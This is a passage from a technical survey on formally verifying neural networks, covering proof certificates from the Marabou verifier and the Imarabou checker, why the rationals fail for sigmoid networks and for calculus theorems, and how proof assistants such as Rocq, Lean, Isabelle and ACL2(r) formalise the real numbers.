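Marabou also tightens bounds as it searches, often thousands of times. Storing a separate proof for each step would take too much memory, so Marabou keeps one list of multipliers for each variable's current upper bound and one for its lower bound. Each list gives a derivation of that bound directly from the bounds that hold at that node of the tree. Some tightenings follow from a ReLU rather than from a linear equation. For instance, if f = ReLU(b), then f ≤ 5 implies b ≤ 5. The certificate records these tightenings as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it matches a rule on a fixed list.

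Isac and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Marabou reported "no counterexample" for 113 questions, and its certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed on 77 leaves, in 16 of the questions, probably because of rounding in Marabou's floating-point arithmetic. A more precise solver, cvc5, then confirmed that all 77 cases were impossible, taking less than 20 seconds for each, so Marabou's answers were right despite the errors in its certificates. Producing certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average. The certificates did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the question before the search starts.

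Certificate size is a more basic limit. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that it depends on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Short certificates for every question would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how to shrink the certificates that Marabou produces.

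### A checker with proofs in Imandra

Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could affect its answers. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025), a worthwhile checker should be much simpler than the solver and have strong guarantees that its code is correct. The C++ program was much simpler than the solver but lacked those guarantees.

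In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) rewrote the proof checker in Imandra, where the same code can be run and reasoned about. Imandra's built-in solver had required integer weights, but ordinary Imandra programs can calculate with exact fractions. The type is called `real`, but for linear problems Imandra computes with exact rationals, according to *CheckINN*, also by Desmartin and colleagues. Checking a certificate involves only additions, multiplications and comparisons, so it needs only rational numbers.

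Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, completed the main proofs for this checker, now named Imarabou. They proved in Imandra that:

- if the multipliers pass the test at a leaf, the linear system there has no solution;
- the two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility;
- each of the eight ReLU rules for tightening bounds is valid.

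The first of these needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that valid multipliers rule out a solution. The solver relies on the other half, that multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, because it has to find them. Desmartin and colleagues also showed on paper that Marabou's multipliers can always be converted to the form that Imarabou uses. A mistake in that argument could make Imarabou reject a valid certificate, but not accept an invalid one.

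One important theorem was left for future work: whenever the complete program accepts a tree, the original question has no counterexample. The three results above are the main parts of its proof, but nobody had yet combined them. A user also has to trust the translation of the checker into OCaml, the OCaml compiler, the library for exact arithmetic and Imandra itself. The question that Imarabou receives also has to describe the intended network and property, and the certificate cannot establish that it does.

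Exact checking was much slower. The 2023 version took about 150 times as long as the C++ program on ACAS Xu certificates, though still less than 40 minutes for all the examples tried. In 2024, Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on 90 questions about a network that steers a small robot. The C++ checker averaged about 0.05 seconds and Imarabou about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Both accepted every certificate, so exact arithmetic exposed no error in this test. Desmartin and colleagues expected exact arithmetic to cause some slowdown, but attributed much of the slowdown to data structures they had chosen to make the proofs easier.

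### How long the fractions become

Trained networks fit this framework because their finite floating-point weights are already fractions, with powers of two as denominators. (The special values for infinity and "not a number" are not rational, but a usable network should not contain them.)

Exact results get longer from layer to layer. Suppose that every input, weight and bias has at most k binary digits after the point. The product of a weight and an input then has at most 2k digits after the point, and adding these products and the bias, then applying ReLU, doesn't increase this maximum. Each later layer multiplies by another weight, which can add k more digits, so the output of L layers can need (L + 1)k digits. A network with one neuron per layer, an input of 2⁻ᵏ, weights of 2⁻ᵏ and no biases reaches this limit, because its output is 2 to the power −(L + 1)k.

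The 32-bit number nearest to 1/10 has 27 binary digits after the point. If no input, weight or bias has more than 27, the outputs of a ten-layer network have at most 297. That is far too many for a 32-bit number but easy to store as an exact fraction. Floating-point arithmetic keeps the length fixed by rounding, which can remove whole terms from a sum. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in 64-bit arithmetic when results are rounded downwards.

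The denominator of a sum grows faster when the fractions have unrelated denominators. The sum 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 has the denominator 105, and a neuron with hundreds of inputs can combine hundreds of different denominators. Denominators that are powers of two avoid this, because the largest is a multiple of all the others. Division can introduce new denominators, but Isac and colleagues note that checking a certificate requires no division. If the network, the bounds and the multipliers all come from floating-point numbers, every denominator in the check is a power of two.

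### Where the equivalence stops

An equation that multiplies variables together can have real solutions but no rational ones. The equation x² = 2 has only the solutions √2 and −√2, which are both irrational. With two variables, x² + y² = 3 has infinitely many real solutions, which form a circle, but no rational ones. If it had a rational solution, we could write x = a/c and y = b/c, where a, b and c are integers with no common factor greater than 1 and c is not 0. Then a² + b² = 3c². A square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so a² + b² can be a multiple of 3 only if a and b both are. Then 9 divides 3c², so 3 divides c as well, which contradicts the assumption that a, b and c have no common factor.

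Fourier–Motzkin elimination fails here because solving x² ≤ 2 for x gives the bounds −√2 and √2, which are not rational. For example, a network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying ReLU can compute g(x) = (x² − 2)². On [0, 2], g(x) > 0 for every rational x, but g(√2) = 0, so a proof over the rationals that g is positive would give false assurance about real inputs.

The weaker claim g(x) ≥ 0 does carry over to the reals. Every real number in the interval is a limit of rational ones, and a continuous function that is never negative at the rational points cannot be negative at their limits. A strict inequality may not carry over, because a limit of positive values can be 0. A claim may also fail to carry over when an equation constrains the inputs. For example, any claim about inputs with x² + y² = 3 is true over the rationals, because no rational inputs satisfy the equation.

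For ReLU networks, robustness on rational inputs implies robustness on real inputs even when distance is Euclidean, although Euclidean distance also involves squares. If a tie between classes counts as an error, the misclassified inputs form finitely many polyhedra with rational coefficients. In each polyhedron, the point nearest to a given rational point solves linear equations with rational coefficients, so it is rational too. If a ball centred on that given point contains a misclassified real input, it therefore also contains the nearest point of that input's polyhedron, which is a rational counterexample.

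Algorithms exist for polynomial inequalities over the reals, and Imandra supports exact reasoning about numbers such as √2. However, smooth activations such as the sigmoid are not polynomials.

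## Which facts about networks fail over the rationals?

The sigmoid of a rational number is almost always irrational, so the values in a sigmoid network generally stop being rational at the first activation function. The usual definition of a derivative still works over the rationals, and x³ still has derivative 3x². But the theorems that use a function's derivative to draw conclusions about the function become false, as do the theorems that guarantee that maxima and limits exist.

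### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

The sigmoid's irrational values come from the exponential function. Conrad, in *Irrationality of π and e*, proves that eʳ is irrational for every non-zero rational r. It is enough to prove this for positive integers a, because if e^(a/b) were rational, so would be its b-th power, eᵃ, and negative powers are reciprocals of positive ones. For each n, let

f(x) = xⁿ(a − x)ⁿ/n!

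and let F be the sum of f and all its derivatives. Integration by parts gives

eᵃ·F(0) − F(a) = ∫₀ᵃ e^(a−x) f(x) dx.

The integral is positive and at most a·eᵃ·(a²/4)ⁿ/n!, which tends to 0 as n grows. But F(0) and F(a) are integers, so if eᵃ were a fraction with denominator B, the left side would always be a positive multiple of 1/B and could not tend to 0. For a = 2, the left side is 4e² − 28, or about 1.556, when n = 2, and about 0.00004 when n = 8.

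*Irrational numbers from THE BOOK* (Paulson, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of the same theorem in Isabelle. The proof also uses derivatives and integrals of real functions, so even this proof that the exponential of a rational number can be irrational relies on real analysis.

The common smooth activation functions inherit the problem:

- If sigmoid(z) were a rational number q, then e^(−z) = 1/q − 1 would be rational too. For rational z, this happens only at z = 0, where the sigmoid is 1/2.
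- Since tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1, tanh is also irrational at every rational z except 0.
- If the first entry of a softmax were a rational number q, then 1/q would equal the sum of the powers e^(zⱼ − z₁). The Hermite–Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem rules this out for rational scores unless they are all equal. Paulson notes that Isabelle's archive already contains a proof of that theorem.

None of these functions can therefore have the type "rational to rational" in a proof assistant.

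When a classifier ends in a softmax, a proof can leave out the softmax and define the predicted class from the scores, because the exponential is increasing and so softmax keeps the ranking of the classes. The proof then needs no real numbers. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* that most work on verifying robustness takes this approach.

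They also note that it doesn't work for transformers, the networks behind language models, which use softmax in intermediate layers, where later layers depend on its exact values. Claims about a classifier's confidence also depend on these values. With two classes, class 1 has probability at least 9/10 exactly when its score exceeds the other by at least ln 9, an irrational number close to 2.1972. A lead of 2.2 is a rational bound that suffices, but showing this requires proving that e^2.2 is at least 9, which is a fact about a real function.

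### The mean value theorem

The mean value theorem states that if a function f is continuous on [a, b] and differentiable between a and b, then at some point c between a and b its derivative equals the average slope, (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). Over the rationals, the theorem fails for the step function g, where g(x) is 1 if x is positive and x² > 2, and 0 otherwise.

On the real line, g jumps at √2. On the rationals there is no point at which it jumps. Around any rational a, take the interval of radius

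δ = min(1, |a² − 2|/(2|a| + 1)).

This radius is positive because a² is never 2, and g is constant on the rational points within the interval. So g has derivative 0 at every rational number. But g(1) = 0 and g(2) = 1, so the average slope of g between 1 and 2 is 1, and g does not have derivative 1 at any rational c.

The function has no Lipschitz constant either. It rises by 1 between 1.41 and 1.42, a slope of 100. Between 1.414 and 1.415 the slope is 1,000, and it grows without limit for closer pairs. So over the rationals, a bound on a function's gradient does not limit how much the function can change.

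Many robustness bounds depend on that inference. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) takes the largest gradient of the margin between two classes as the margin's Lipschitz constant L, and divides the margin by L to get a safe radius. Suppose a classifier has scores y₁ = 1/2 and y₂ = g(x). At x = 1, class 1 leads by 1/2. The gradient of the margin is 0 everywhere, so L = 1 is a generous bound, and the method gives a safe radius of 1/2. But the classifier outputs class 2 at x = 1.42, which is within that radius.

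Deriving L from the gradient is the step that fails over the rationals. If L is a Lipschitz constant, the margin can fall by at most L times the distance in any of the number systems discussed here. Weng and colleagues point out that their proof of the safe radius avoids the mean value theorem by assuming Lipschitz continuity.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) requires the domain to be convex for the largest gradient to be a Lipschitz constant. In a convex domain, the straight line between any two inputs stays inside the domain. Otherwise, a function could be 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate one, with derivative 0 throughout. The rationals between 1 and 2 behave like two such intervals, with the break at √2.

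The theorem still fails if we add √2 and similar numbers to the rationals. *Real Analysis in Reverse* (Propp, 2012) shows that if the mean value theorem holds in a number system with the usual rules of arithmetic and order, that system must be complete, and hence a copy of the real numbers. Even the statement "a function with derivative 0 is constant" implies completeness. The real algebraic numbers, the real roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, include √2 but not e, so a step function that jumps at e is a counterexample there. *Five Circles* (Cantuba, 2026) cites a survey that lists 72 statements equivalent to completeness.

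The function g is not a network anyone would train, and its existence doesn't make ordinary networks less robust. The sigmoid changes by at most 1/4 of the change in its input, and this holds for rational inputs because it holds for all real ones. But the general theorem that proves it doesn't hold over the rationals. Luo and colleagues derive the constant 1/4 from the sigmoid's derivative and correct earlier papers that had given it as 1.

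Some activation functions don't need the theorem. For ReLU, comparing cases shows that |max(0, x) − max(0, y)| ≤ |x − y|. Even a smooth function can have an algebraic proof. The softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), is differentiable everywhere and maps rationals to rationals. For x and y of at least 0, the difference between its values is

x/(1 + x) − y/(1 + y) = (x − y)/((1 + x)(1 + y)),

which is no larger in size than x − y. The other cases are just as short, so softsign has Lipschitz constant 1 over the rationals. The sigmoid has no proof of this kind, since any argument about it has to use some property of the exponential.

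### Euclidean distances

Euclidean distance between rational points can also be irrational, as with the distance √2 from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Squaring often avoids the problem. For a non-negative rational ε, the condition ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε is equivalent to ‖x − x̂‖² ≤ ε², which contains only sums and products. Likewise, a non-negative margin m is large enough for a Lipschitz constant L if L²‖x − x̂‖² < m². Both conditions rely on the fact that squaring preserves order on non-negative numbers, which can be proved without real analysis.

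Squaring is not enough for the matrices in a network. The operator norm of a matrix W is the smallest number K such that ‖Wv‖ ≤ K‖v‖ for every vector v. It's the Lipschitz constant of multiplication by W. Suppose W maps (v₁, v₂) to (v₁ + v₂, v₂). Its operator norm is (1 + √5)/2, and the square of that is (3 + √5)/2, which is still irrational. A proof can use a slightly larger rational number instead. For example, K² = 2.62 works because

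2.62(v₁² + v₂²) − (v₁ + v₂)² − v₂² = 1.62v₁² − 2v₁v₂ + 0.62v₂²,

and the right side is never negative, since 1.62 × 0.62 is greater than 1. The overestimate makes the guaranteed radius slightly smaller but keeps it valid.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a complete robustness checker on this principle in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier, and their proof uses no derivatives. For a ReLU network, the program multiplies upper bounds on the layers' operator norms to get a Lipschitz bound for each pair of classes. It then certifies an output by comparing the margins with these bounds, which takes little computation.

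Dafny's type `real` stands for real numbers in proofs, but compiled programs store its values as exact fractions. Tobler and colleagues could not write a square root function that Dafny would compile. Instead, they specified the square root of x, for use in proofs only, as the non-negative number whose square is x, and had the program calculate upper bounds on it. The correctness proof therefore assumes that every non-negative number has a square root, which is false over the rationals, even though the program calculates only with rationals.

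### The extreme value theorem

A continuous real function on a closed, bounded interval has a largest value. The function p(x) = 2x − x³ on [0, 1] shows that this fails over the rationals. For two points x and y,

p(y) − p(x) = (y − x)(2 − x² − xy − y²).

If 3x² < 2, an input slightly larger than x gives a larger value, and if 3x² > 2, a slightly smaller input does. No rational x satisfies 3x² = 2, so every rational input has another nearby that gives a larger value, and none attains the maximum. The value rises from 1.08856 at 0.81 to 1.08866 at 0.816, approaching the real maximum at the irrational input √(2/3).

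If p measures the damage done by a perturbation of size x, then there is no worst perturbation. A proof can't start with "the input in the ball with the smallest margin", because no such input exists. Weng and colleagues' definition of L as the largest gradient on a closed, bounded set has the same problem.

Over the rationals, a continuous function on a closed interval may have no upper bound. The function 1/(x² − 2)² is continuous and takes a rational value at every rational x in [0, 2], but it grows without limit near √2. Brodie (1999) shows that the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous function that goes from negative to positive must be 0 somewhere in between, also fails for continuous functions on the rationals. For example, x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2 but is not 0 at any rational number.

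Robustness itself doesn't require a worst perturbation. It requires a bound that holds for every perturbation, and for p such a bound has a short proof with fractions. For any x and c that are at least 0,

x³ − 3c²x + 2c³ = (x − c)²(x + 2c) ≥ 0.

Rearranging gives p(x) ≤ (2 − 3c²)x + 2c³. With c = 0.8165, the coefficient of x is negative, so p(x) ≤ 2c³, or about 1.08868. This bound is within 0.00002 of the true maximum. A checker can confirm the argument with exact arithmetic.

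The bound also extends to real inputs by the earlier limit argument for continuous functions, and so does a Lipschitz bound. Both extensions require the network to be continuous on the reals, which is a theorem about real numbers even when the bound was proved with fractions. Continuity at every rational input is not enough, because g has this property but has no continuous extension to √2.

### Convergence of training

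Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving its weights a small step against the gradient of a loss function. Suppose there is one weight x, the loss is (x² − 2)²/4, and the step size is 1/10. The gradient is x³ − 2x, so each step replaces x with

x + x(2 − x²)/10.

Starting from x = 1, the weights are 1, 1.1, 1.1869, 1.2571 (rounded), and so on. They are all rational and keep increasing. On the real line they converge to √2, since

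√2 − x_new = (√2 − x)(1 − x(√2 + x)/10),

and for x between 1 and √2 the last factor lies between 0.6 and 0.76. Over the rationals the sequence has no limit. A limit would have to be a value that the update leaves unchanged, but the only such rational number is 0, and the weights never go below 1.

This example violates two theorems that convergence proofs commonly use. The first is that every bounded increasing sequence has a limit. The second is that repeatedly applying a contraction, a function that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor below 1, gives a sequence that converges to a fixed point. On the interval [1, 3/2], the update multiplies distances by at most 0.9, but it has no rational fixed point. Propp shows that each of these theorems, like the mean value theorem, is equivalent to completeness.

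A theorem about the loss can avoid the missing limit. Let u = 2 − x², which starts at 1. One step changes it to

u(1 − x²/5 − x²u/100).

As long as x² is at least 1 and less than 2, and u is between 0 and 1, the factor in brackets is positive and at most 4/5. So after n steps u is positive and at most (4/5)ⁿ, and the loss is at most (16/25)ⁿ/4. This proves, with rational arithmetic alone, that the loss tends to 0. The bound also gives a number of steps that is enough for a given accuracy, which a statement of convergence alone would not. The perceptron convergence theorem doesn't involve limits either, because it bounds the number of corrections before training stops.

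Proving such a theorem is much easier than running the training exactly. In this example, the weight after n steps has (3ⁿ − 1)/2 digits after the decimal point, which is 4 digits after two steps, 29,524 after ten and about 1.7 billion after twenty. With a sigmoid, exact rational training usually fails at the first step because the gradient is irrational.

### Approximation

Universal approximation theorems state that networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as we like. Over the rationals, g is a counterexample to this as well. Suppose a ReLU network N stayed within 1/4 of g on the rationals between 1 and 2. Then N would be at most 1/4 just below √2 and at least 3/4 just above it. But N has a Lipschitz constant, so it cannot rise by 1/2 over arbitrarily short distances. The 2015 paper *Would Real Analysis be complete without the Fundamental Theorem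 of Calculus?* includes the Weierstrass approximation theorem, a similar result for polynomials, among the statements equivalent to completeness.

The theorem still holds over the rationals for uniformly continuous functions, meaning that for each ε, a single δ works across the whole interval. A network can join the function's values at a grid of rational points with straight lines, and a fine enough grid keeps the error below any chosen ε. Over the reals, every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is uniformly continuous. Cantuba also lists this fact as equivalent to completeness.

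Replacing the sigmoid with an approximation can also keep a network within the rationals. Suppose a function s maps rationals to rationals and differs from the sigmoid by at most η at every input. In a network with one hidden layer, using s instead of the sigmoid changes the difference between two scores by at most η times the sum of |vᵢ − wᵢ|, where vᵢ and wᵢ are the weights from hidden neuron i to the two scores. With ten hidden neurons, vᵢ = 1 and wᵢ = −1, that sum is 20. The piecewise-linear replacement from the StarChild example has an error of just under 0.12, so a lead of 2.4 in the rational network guarantees the same class in the original. With an error of 1/1000, the required lead would be only 0.02.

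After η is chosen, all the calculations are rational. The claim that s stays within η of the sigmoid goes beyond rational arithmetic because it involves the sigmoid itself, and proving it requires facts about the exponential. Without that proof, the result applies only to the network that uses s in place of the sigmoid.

Imandra can also represent such a function by a recursive program that produces better and better rational approximations. Desmartin and colleagues suggest using Cauchy sequences, whose terms eventually stay within any chosen distance of each other. Cauchy sequences are a standard way to construct the real numbers, so a user who develops them enough to prove theorems about limits and derivatives has begun to build a real analysis library.

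## What does a real analysis library provide?

The usual proof that the sigmoid has Lipschitz constant 1/4 needs the exponential function and the mean value theorem. A real analysis library supplies both. It starts with a type of real numbers and adds layers of theory about limits, continuity, derivatives, the exponential and integrals.

### Assuming or constructing the real numbers

The quickest way to give a proof assistant real numbers is to assume them, as Coq did until 2019 with axioms such as x + y = y + x. Boldo, Lelay and Melquiond (2012), in *Improving Real Analysis in Coq*, single out three axioms that went beyond the ordinary laws of arithmetic and order:

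- for every real x, there is an integer greater than x and at most x + 1;
- the reals are complete;
- for any two reals x and y, one can decide whether x < y, x = y or x > y.

If axioms contradict each other, every statement becomes provable, including false ones. Constructing the reals from the rationals reduces this risk because the laws of arithmetic become theorems instead of axioms. *Formalization of Filter-Method Construction for Real Numbers in Coq* (Dou and Yu, 2026) traces the two classic constructions to Cantor and Dedekind in the nineteenth century.

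Cantor's method represents a real number by a sequence of rationals that approaches it. *On the Constructive Dedekind Reals* (2015) gives a precise version, which pairs a sequence r₀, r₁, r₂, … with a function f, called a modulus, such that |rₘ − rₙ| < 1/2ᵏ whenever m and n are both at least f(k). For example, the decimals 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … with f(k) = k represent √2. The decimals that approach √2 from above also represent it, because two sequences represent the same real number when their difference tends to 0. Addition and multiplication work term by term. Lean's library mathlib uses Cauchy sequences because, according to its documentation page *Real numbers from Cauchy sequences*, the laws of arithmetic carry over easily from the rationals.

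Dedekind's method represents a real number by the set of all rationals below it. Rocq's current library stores this set as a function from the rationals to true or false, which must satisfy three conditions:

- if it is true at r, it is true at every rational below r;
- it is true somewhere and false somewhere;
- there is no largest rational at which it is true.

In Dedekind's construction, √2 is the function that is true at a rational q when q is negative or q² < 2. This defines a number where the rationals have a gap. Least upper bounds are simple if each function is treated as the set of rationals where it is true, since the union of a bounded collection of these sets is again such a set. Multiplication is more awkward to define because of negative numbers.

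Dou and Yu formalise a third construction, which first extends the rationals with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. Their proof that it works assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

In classical mathematics, all of these constructions produce equivalent versions of the real numbers. *Computer Formalization of the Real Numbers in Lean 4* (Halonen, 2025) notes that any two ordered fields with least upper bounds are isomorphic, meaning that their elements match up in a way that preserves arithmetic and order. A theorem about the sigmoid therefore doesn't depend on whether the library builds the reals from sequences or cuts.

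### Classical and constructive logic

The choice of logic has more effect on what users can prove. Classical logic accepts that every statement is either true or false. In constructive logic, a proof of "P or Q" must prove P or prove Q, and a proof that something exists must construct an example.

Boldo and colleagues show that the old Rocq axioms already implied a strongly classical principle, the limited principle of omniscience. Let P be a property that a program can check for each natural number n. Define f(n) as 1/(n + 1) if n has the property and 0 otherwise. The values of f are bounded above by 1, so they have a least upper bound s, and the axioms let us compare s with 0. If s = 0, no number has the property. If s > 0, then 1/s − 1 is the smallest number that has it. The axioms thus decide whether any natural number has the property, which no program can do in general by checking the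 numbers one at a time.

Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Reals.ClassicalDedekindReals* now assumes the principle instead and uses it to construct the reals. It has two other logical axioms: functions that agree on every input are equal, and for every statement P, either "not P" or "not not P" holds. The laws of arithmetic that used to be axioms are now theorems, although the Rocq manual still describes the library as an "axiomatization".

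The library also contains constructive reals, which are Cauchy sequences and need none of these axioms. Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Reals.ClassicalConstructiveReals* proves that the classical reals satisfy all the constructive laws, so constructive theorems apply to them too, but not every classical theorem applies to the constructive reals.

CoRN, a library from Nijmegen for Rocq, develops analysis entirely in constructive logic. Dou and Yu report that it grew out of a constructive proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra. Some familiar theorems have to change. For example, a continuous function on a closed interval has a least upper bound, but there is no general method for finding an input that attains it. CoRN also strengthens some definitions, including differentiability, which requires a single δ to work for every point of a closed interval, where the textbook definition allows a different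 δ at each point. The sigmoid satisfies the stronger condition, so this restriction matters little for neural networks. In return, a constructive proof that a number exists contains a method for approximating it, which classical reals generally don't provide.

### From order to integrals

The later layers are similar in most libraries, and each builds on earlier ones:

- Order and completeness: the laws of arithmetic, least upper bounds, and tactics such as Rocq's `ring`, `field` and `lra`, which prove routine equations and linear inequalities.
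- Limits: rules for sums, products and quotients, and the theorem that every Cauchy sequence of reals converges.
- Continuity: the intermediate and extreme value theorems.
- Derivatives in one variable: the limit of (f(x + h) − f(x))/h as h tends to 0, the rules of differentiation, and the mean value theorem.
- Derivatives in many variables: a linear map D for which the error f(x + h) − f(x) − D(h) becomes negligible compared with h as h shrinks.
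- The exponential: usually the sum of the series xⁿ/n!, with proofs that it converges, is positive and is its own derivative.
- Integrals and measure: the area under a function, and a notion of size for very general sets, which is the basis of probability theory.

The completeness of the real numbers is needed well before the mean value theorem. For a rational x, the partial sums of the exponential series are all rational, but proving that they have a limit requires completeness.

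A network has many inputs and even more weights, so statements about its gradient need derivatives in many variables. These derivatives are linear maps, and the chain rule says that the derivative of a composition is the composition of the derivatives. A network's derivative is therefore a composition of one linear map per layer, and training algorithms compute gradients by multiplying the corresponding matrices. Theorems that involve randomness, such as those about a network's expected error on data drawn from a probability distribution, also need measure theory.

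### One notion for all limits

Textbooks define several kinds of limit. The input can approach a point from both sides, from the left only or from the right only, go to +∞ or −∞, or run through the natural numbers. The output can approach a number, +∞ or −∞. That makes 18 combinations, and a library that treated them separately would have to prove similar rules for each.

Filters replace them all with one definition. A filter on a set X is a collection of subsets of X that

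- contains X itself,
- contains A ∩ B whenever it contains A and B, and
- contains every set that includes one of its members.

A filter's members are the sets that count as "everything sufficiently far along". For x → +∞, these are the sets that contain all numbers from some N onwards, and for x → a, they are the sets that contain an interval around a. A function f tends to the number ℓ along a filter if, for every ε > 0, the set of inputs x with |f(x) − ℓ| < ε belongs to the filter.

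The rule for sums now needs only one proof. Suppose f tends to ℓ and g tends to m. Then for any ε > 0, |f(x) − ℓ| < ε/2 on some member A of the filter, and |g(x) − m| < ε/2 on some member B. Both inequalities hold on A ∩ B, which is also a member, so f + g is within ε of ℓ + m there.

*Classical analysis with Coq* (Affeldt, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) presents tactics for the Rocq library MathComp-Analysis that let a user reason about "x near a" without choosing a δ in advance. The proof of a theorem about exchanging two limits took 48 lines in an earlier library and now takes 12, while the proof of the intermediate value theorem went from 128 lines to 57.

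Not everyone finds filters convenient. Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*, call them "perhaps unfamiliar or unnecessarily abstract" for real functions. They proved a lemma in Isabelle that translates limits at infinity back into the textbook form, with an ε and an N. It lets them show that the sigmoid tends to 1 with a familiar estimate:

0 < 1 − σ(x) = 1/(1 + eˣ) < e^(−x).

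The right side is at most ε once x is at least ln(1/ε), so N = ln(1/ε) works.

### Derivatives that always have a value

On paper, writing f′(x) implies that f has a derivative at x. A proof assistant needs a rule for what the expression means when f has no derivative there. Rocq's original library required the user to supply a proof of differentiability as an extra input every time they wrote a derivative. The proof assistant PVS lets the user write f′(x) without supplying that proof first, but adds the differentiability of f to the list of things to prove.

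Most current libraries instead define the derivative as a total function, which returns some value for every f and x. Boldo and colleagues took this approach in the work that became the Coquelicot library. They define the limit of a sequence as the average of its upper and lower limits, or 0 if these are infinite, so the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … has the "limit" 0. Averaging ensures that multiplying any sequence by a constant multiplies its limit by the same constant, so the rule (cf)′ = c·f′ holds without any assumption about f. The user proves differentiability separately, only where a theorem requires it.

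The value a library gives the derivative at a point where none exists is a convention, not a fact about the function, and libraries differ. ReLU has slope 0 to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right, so it has no derivative at 0. Coquelicot's formula approaches the point from the right and returns 1. Mathlib sets the derivative to 0 wherever none exists. Isabelle uses an operator that picks a number with the required property, and if there is no such number, nobody can prove which value it picks.

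Coquelicot and mathlib assign a value to a function's derivative even at points where the derivative doesn't exist, and a theorem's statement can be misleading if its author overlooks this. For example, let s(x) be 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. This function has no derivative at 0, but both libraries assign it the derivative 0 there, and its derivative is 0 everywhere else. One can therefore prove that the derivative of s is 0 everywhere, even though s jumps at 0. The mean value theorem remains correct because it also requires the function to be differentiable, which s is not. Similarly, a bound on a network's gradient implies nothing about robustness without a separate hypothesis that the network is differentiable.

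Division follows the same pattern. In Coq, the inverse of 0 is 0, which the documentation calls a "convenient choice". This causes no contradiction, because the law x · (1/x) = 1 applies only to non-zero x. The convention doesn't affect the sigmoid, because its denominator is never 0.

### The main libraries

In *Formalization of real analysis* (2015), Boldo, Lelay and Melquiond surveyed seven proof assistants and several large libraries built on them. A table from the survey, which Affeldt, Cohen and colleagues reproduce, lists Coq's own library as covering only functions of one variable. Isabelle, HOL Light and Mizar already handled any number of variables. Since then, Rocq has replaced its axioms for the reals with a construction, and two of today's main libraries, MathComp-Analysis and mathlib, have appeared.

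| Library | Real numbers | Logic | Variables | Integrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq's standard reals with Coquelicot | Dedekind cuts | Three logical axioms | Mostly one or two | Riemann |
| MathComp-Analysis (Rocq) | Any type with the required structure | Classical, with choice | Any number | Lebesgue |
| HOL-Analysis (Isabelle) | Cauchy sequences | Classical, with choice | Any number | Gauge and Lebesgue |
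| mathlib (Lean) | Cauchy sequences | Classical, with choice | Any number | Lebesgue |
| CoRN (Rocq) | Cauchy sequences | Constructive | Mostly one or two | Riemann |

The Riemann integral approximates an area with thin vertical strips. The Lebesgue integral, which is based on measure theory, covers more functions and is standard in probability. The gauge integral refines Riemann's method by letting the permitted width of the strips vary from place to place.

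Coquelicot extends Rocq's standard library without adding axioms, and theorems connect its definitions to the standard library's. Its `auto_derive` tactic computes derivatives and leaves the user to prove the side conditions. Coquelicot remains in use, and Debian packages version 3.4.3 as *libcoq-coquelicot*.

MathComp-Analysis uses stronger axioms to make proofs shorter. It assumes that equivalent statements are equal, that functions with equal values are equal, and a form of the axiom of choice, which turns a proof that something exists into an object. Its theorems apply to any type with the structure of a complete ordered field, including Rocq's standard reals. In 2018 its integrals were still "to be determined", but it now has Lebesgue measure and integration. It also connects to Mathematical Components, a large Rocq algebra library that includes matrices. *Taming Differentiable Logics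 with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) uses the two libraries together because its study of loss functions needed both algebra and analysis.

Most theorems in HOL-Analysis and mathlib apply to whole classes of spaces. A theorem about normed vector spaces, in which every vector has a length, applies to real numbers, complex numbers and lists of n reals without a new proof. mathlib defines the derivative in this general setting, and the one-variable derivative is a special case.

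All five libraries can support a theorem about one sigmoid neuron. The three with multivariable derivatives and Lebesgue integrals are the natural choices for theorems about gradients of whole networks or about random data.

### ACL2 and ACL2(r)

ACL2 is a theorem prover that engineers use mainly to verify hardware and software. Wiedijk's *The Seventeen Provers of the World* includes it in a comparison of proofs that √2 is irrational. ACL2's standard logic has no irrational numbers. Its only numbers are rationals and complex numbers with rational parts, so the classic argument proves that no number has the square 2. A user can't add an axiom that 2 has a square root, because it would contradict this theorem.

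The variant ACL2(r) therefore changes the logic to add the real numbers through non-standard analysis, which works with infinitesimals, numbers smaller in size than every ordinary positive real. An ordinary function f has derivative d at an ordinary number x if (f(x + h) − f(x))/h is infinitely close to d for every non-zero infinitesimal h. For f(x) = x², the quotient is 2x + h, which is infinitely close to 2x. This definition suits ACL2 because it avoids statements of the form "for every ε there is a δ", for which ACL2 has limited support.

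Supporting non-standard analysis requires ACL2(r) to restrict induction, ACL2's main method of proof. In this setting, 0 is an ordinary number, and if n is ordinary then so is n + 1. Unrestricted induction would therefore prove that every natural number is ordinary, which is false because ACL2(r) also has infinitely large natural numbers.

### What Agda offers

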